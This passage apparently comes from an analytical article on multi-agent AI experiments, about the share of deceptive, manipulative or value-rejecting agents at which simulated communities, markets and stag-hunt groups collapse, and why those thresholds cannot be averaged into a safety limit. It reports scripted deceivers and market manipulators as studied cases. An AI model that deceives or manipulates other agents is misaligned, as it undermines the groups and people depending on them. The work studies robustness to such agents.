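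Another test, closer to the idea of an invasion barrier, estimated the distance between the community's stable size and the size below which it tended to die out. When half the residents rejected benevolence, this distance fell from 19 residents to about 5, so a much smaller loss of population could start a collapse. Rejecting power, which sounds harmless, reduced it to about 11, while rejecting tradition increased it slightly. How harmful the agents' values sounded was therefore not a reliable guide to their effect on the community.

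The experiment measures damage to a community whose agents remember only the last three days but keep the values in their instructions. Resources determine which agents survive and which can create new residents, so it might be possible to calculate an invasion barrier. That would require separate figures for agents with and without each value, and data on which values new residents receive, but the published score counts all agents together.

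### Why the thresholds can't be averaged

Averaging these results would be misleading because the experiments measured different things, including the spread of a rumour, the success of a team and the survival of a community. For example, the average of 2% for the largest market and 75% for the Claude groups is about 38%. That is far too high for the market, and it would rule out mixtures in which Claude groups usually reached their target.

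Even the percentages mean different things. The single deceiver in the stag hunt was 25% of the group only because the group had four members. El Mir and colleagues repeated the test with groups of two to six, where one deceiver made up between 50% and 17% of the group, and under the game's rules it ended group success every time. For such a game, it is clearer to say that the group tolerates no deceivers. In the market, a promoter with many followers and a trader with few each count as one agent, although the promoter can reach far more of the market.

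Using the lowest threshold instead of the average doesn't work either. The lowest is zero, from the game in which everyone has to cooperate, and a limit of zero would rule out almost any large population of agents. It would also be needlessly strict for groups that can still function when some agents don't cooperate.

The thresholds also depend on how long the experiment runs. The imitation experiments lasted three rounds, the stag hunt five, the collective-risk game ten and the market 30 days. A market counts as collapsed if it reaches the cutoff on any day, so a longer simulation gives it more chances to collapse.

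A more capable attacker might also need fewer agents. The manipulators in the market followed a set schedule, the deceivers followed a script, and Qwen's missed payments weren't an attack. None of these agents had trained to find the group's weakest point or used opponent shaping to steer what the others learned. Each threshold therefore describes a group's tolerance of one kind of harmful agent, and its tolerance of the worst kind could be much lower.

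A collapse share is a poor safety limit even for the system it was measured in, because the system fails half the time at that share. In the four smaller markets in *WolfSociety*, the chance of collapse rose from 10% to 90% as the share of harmful agents increased by between 1.3 and 2.8 percentage points. An operator who accepts a 10% risk would therefore need a limit noticeably below the collapse share, but twelve runs at each share are too few to set that limit exactly.
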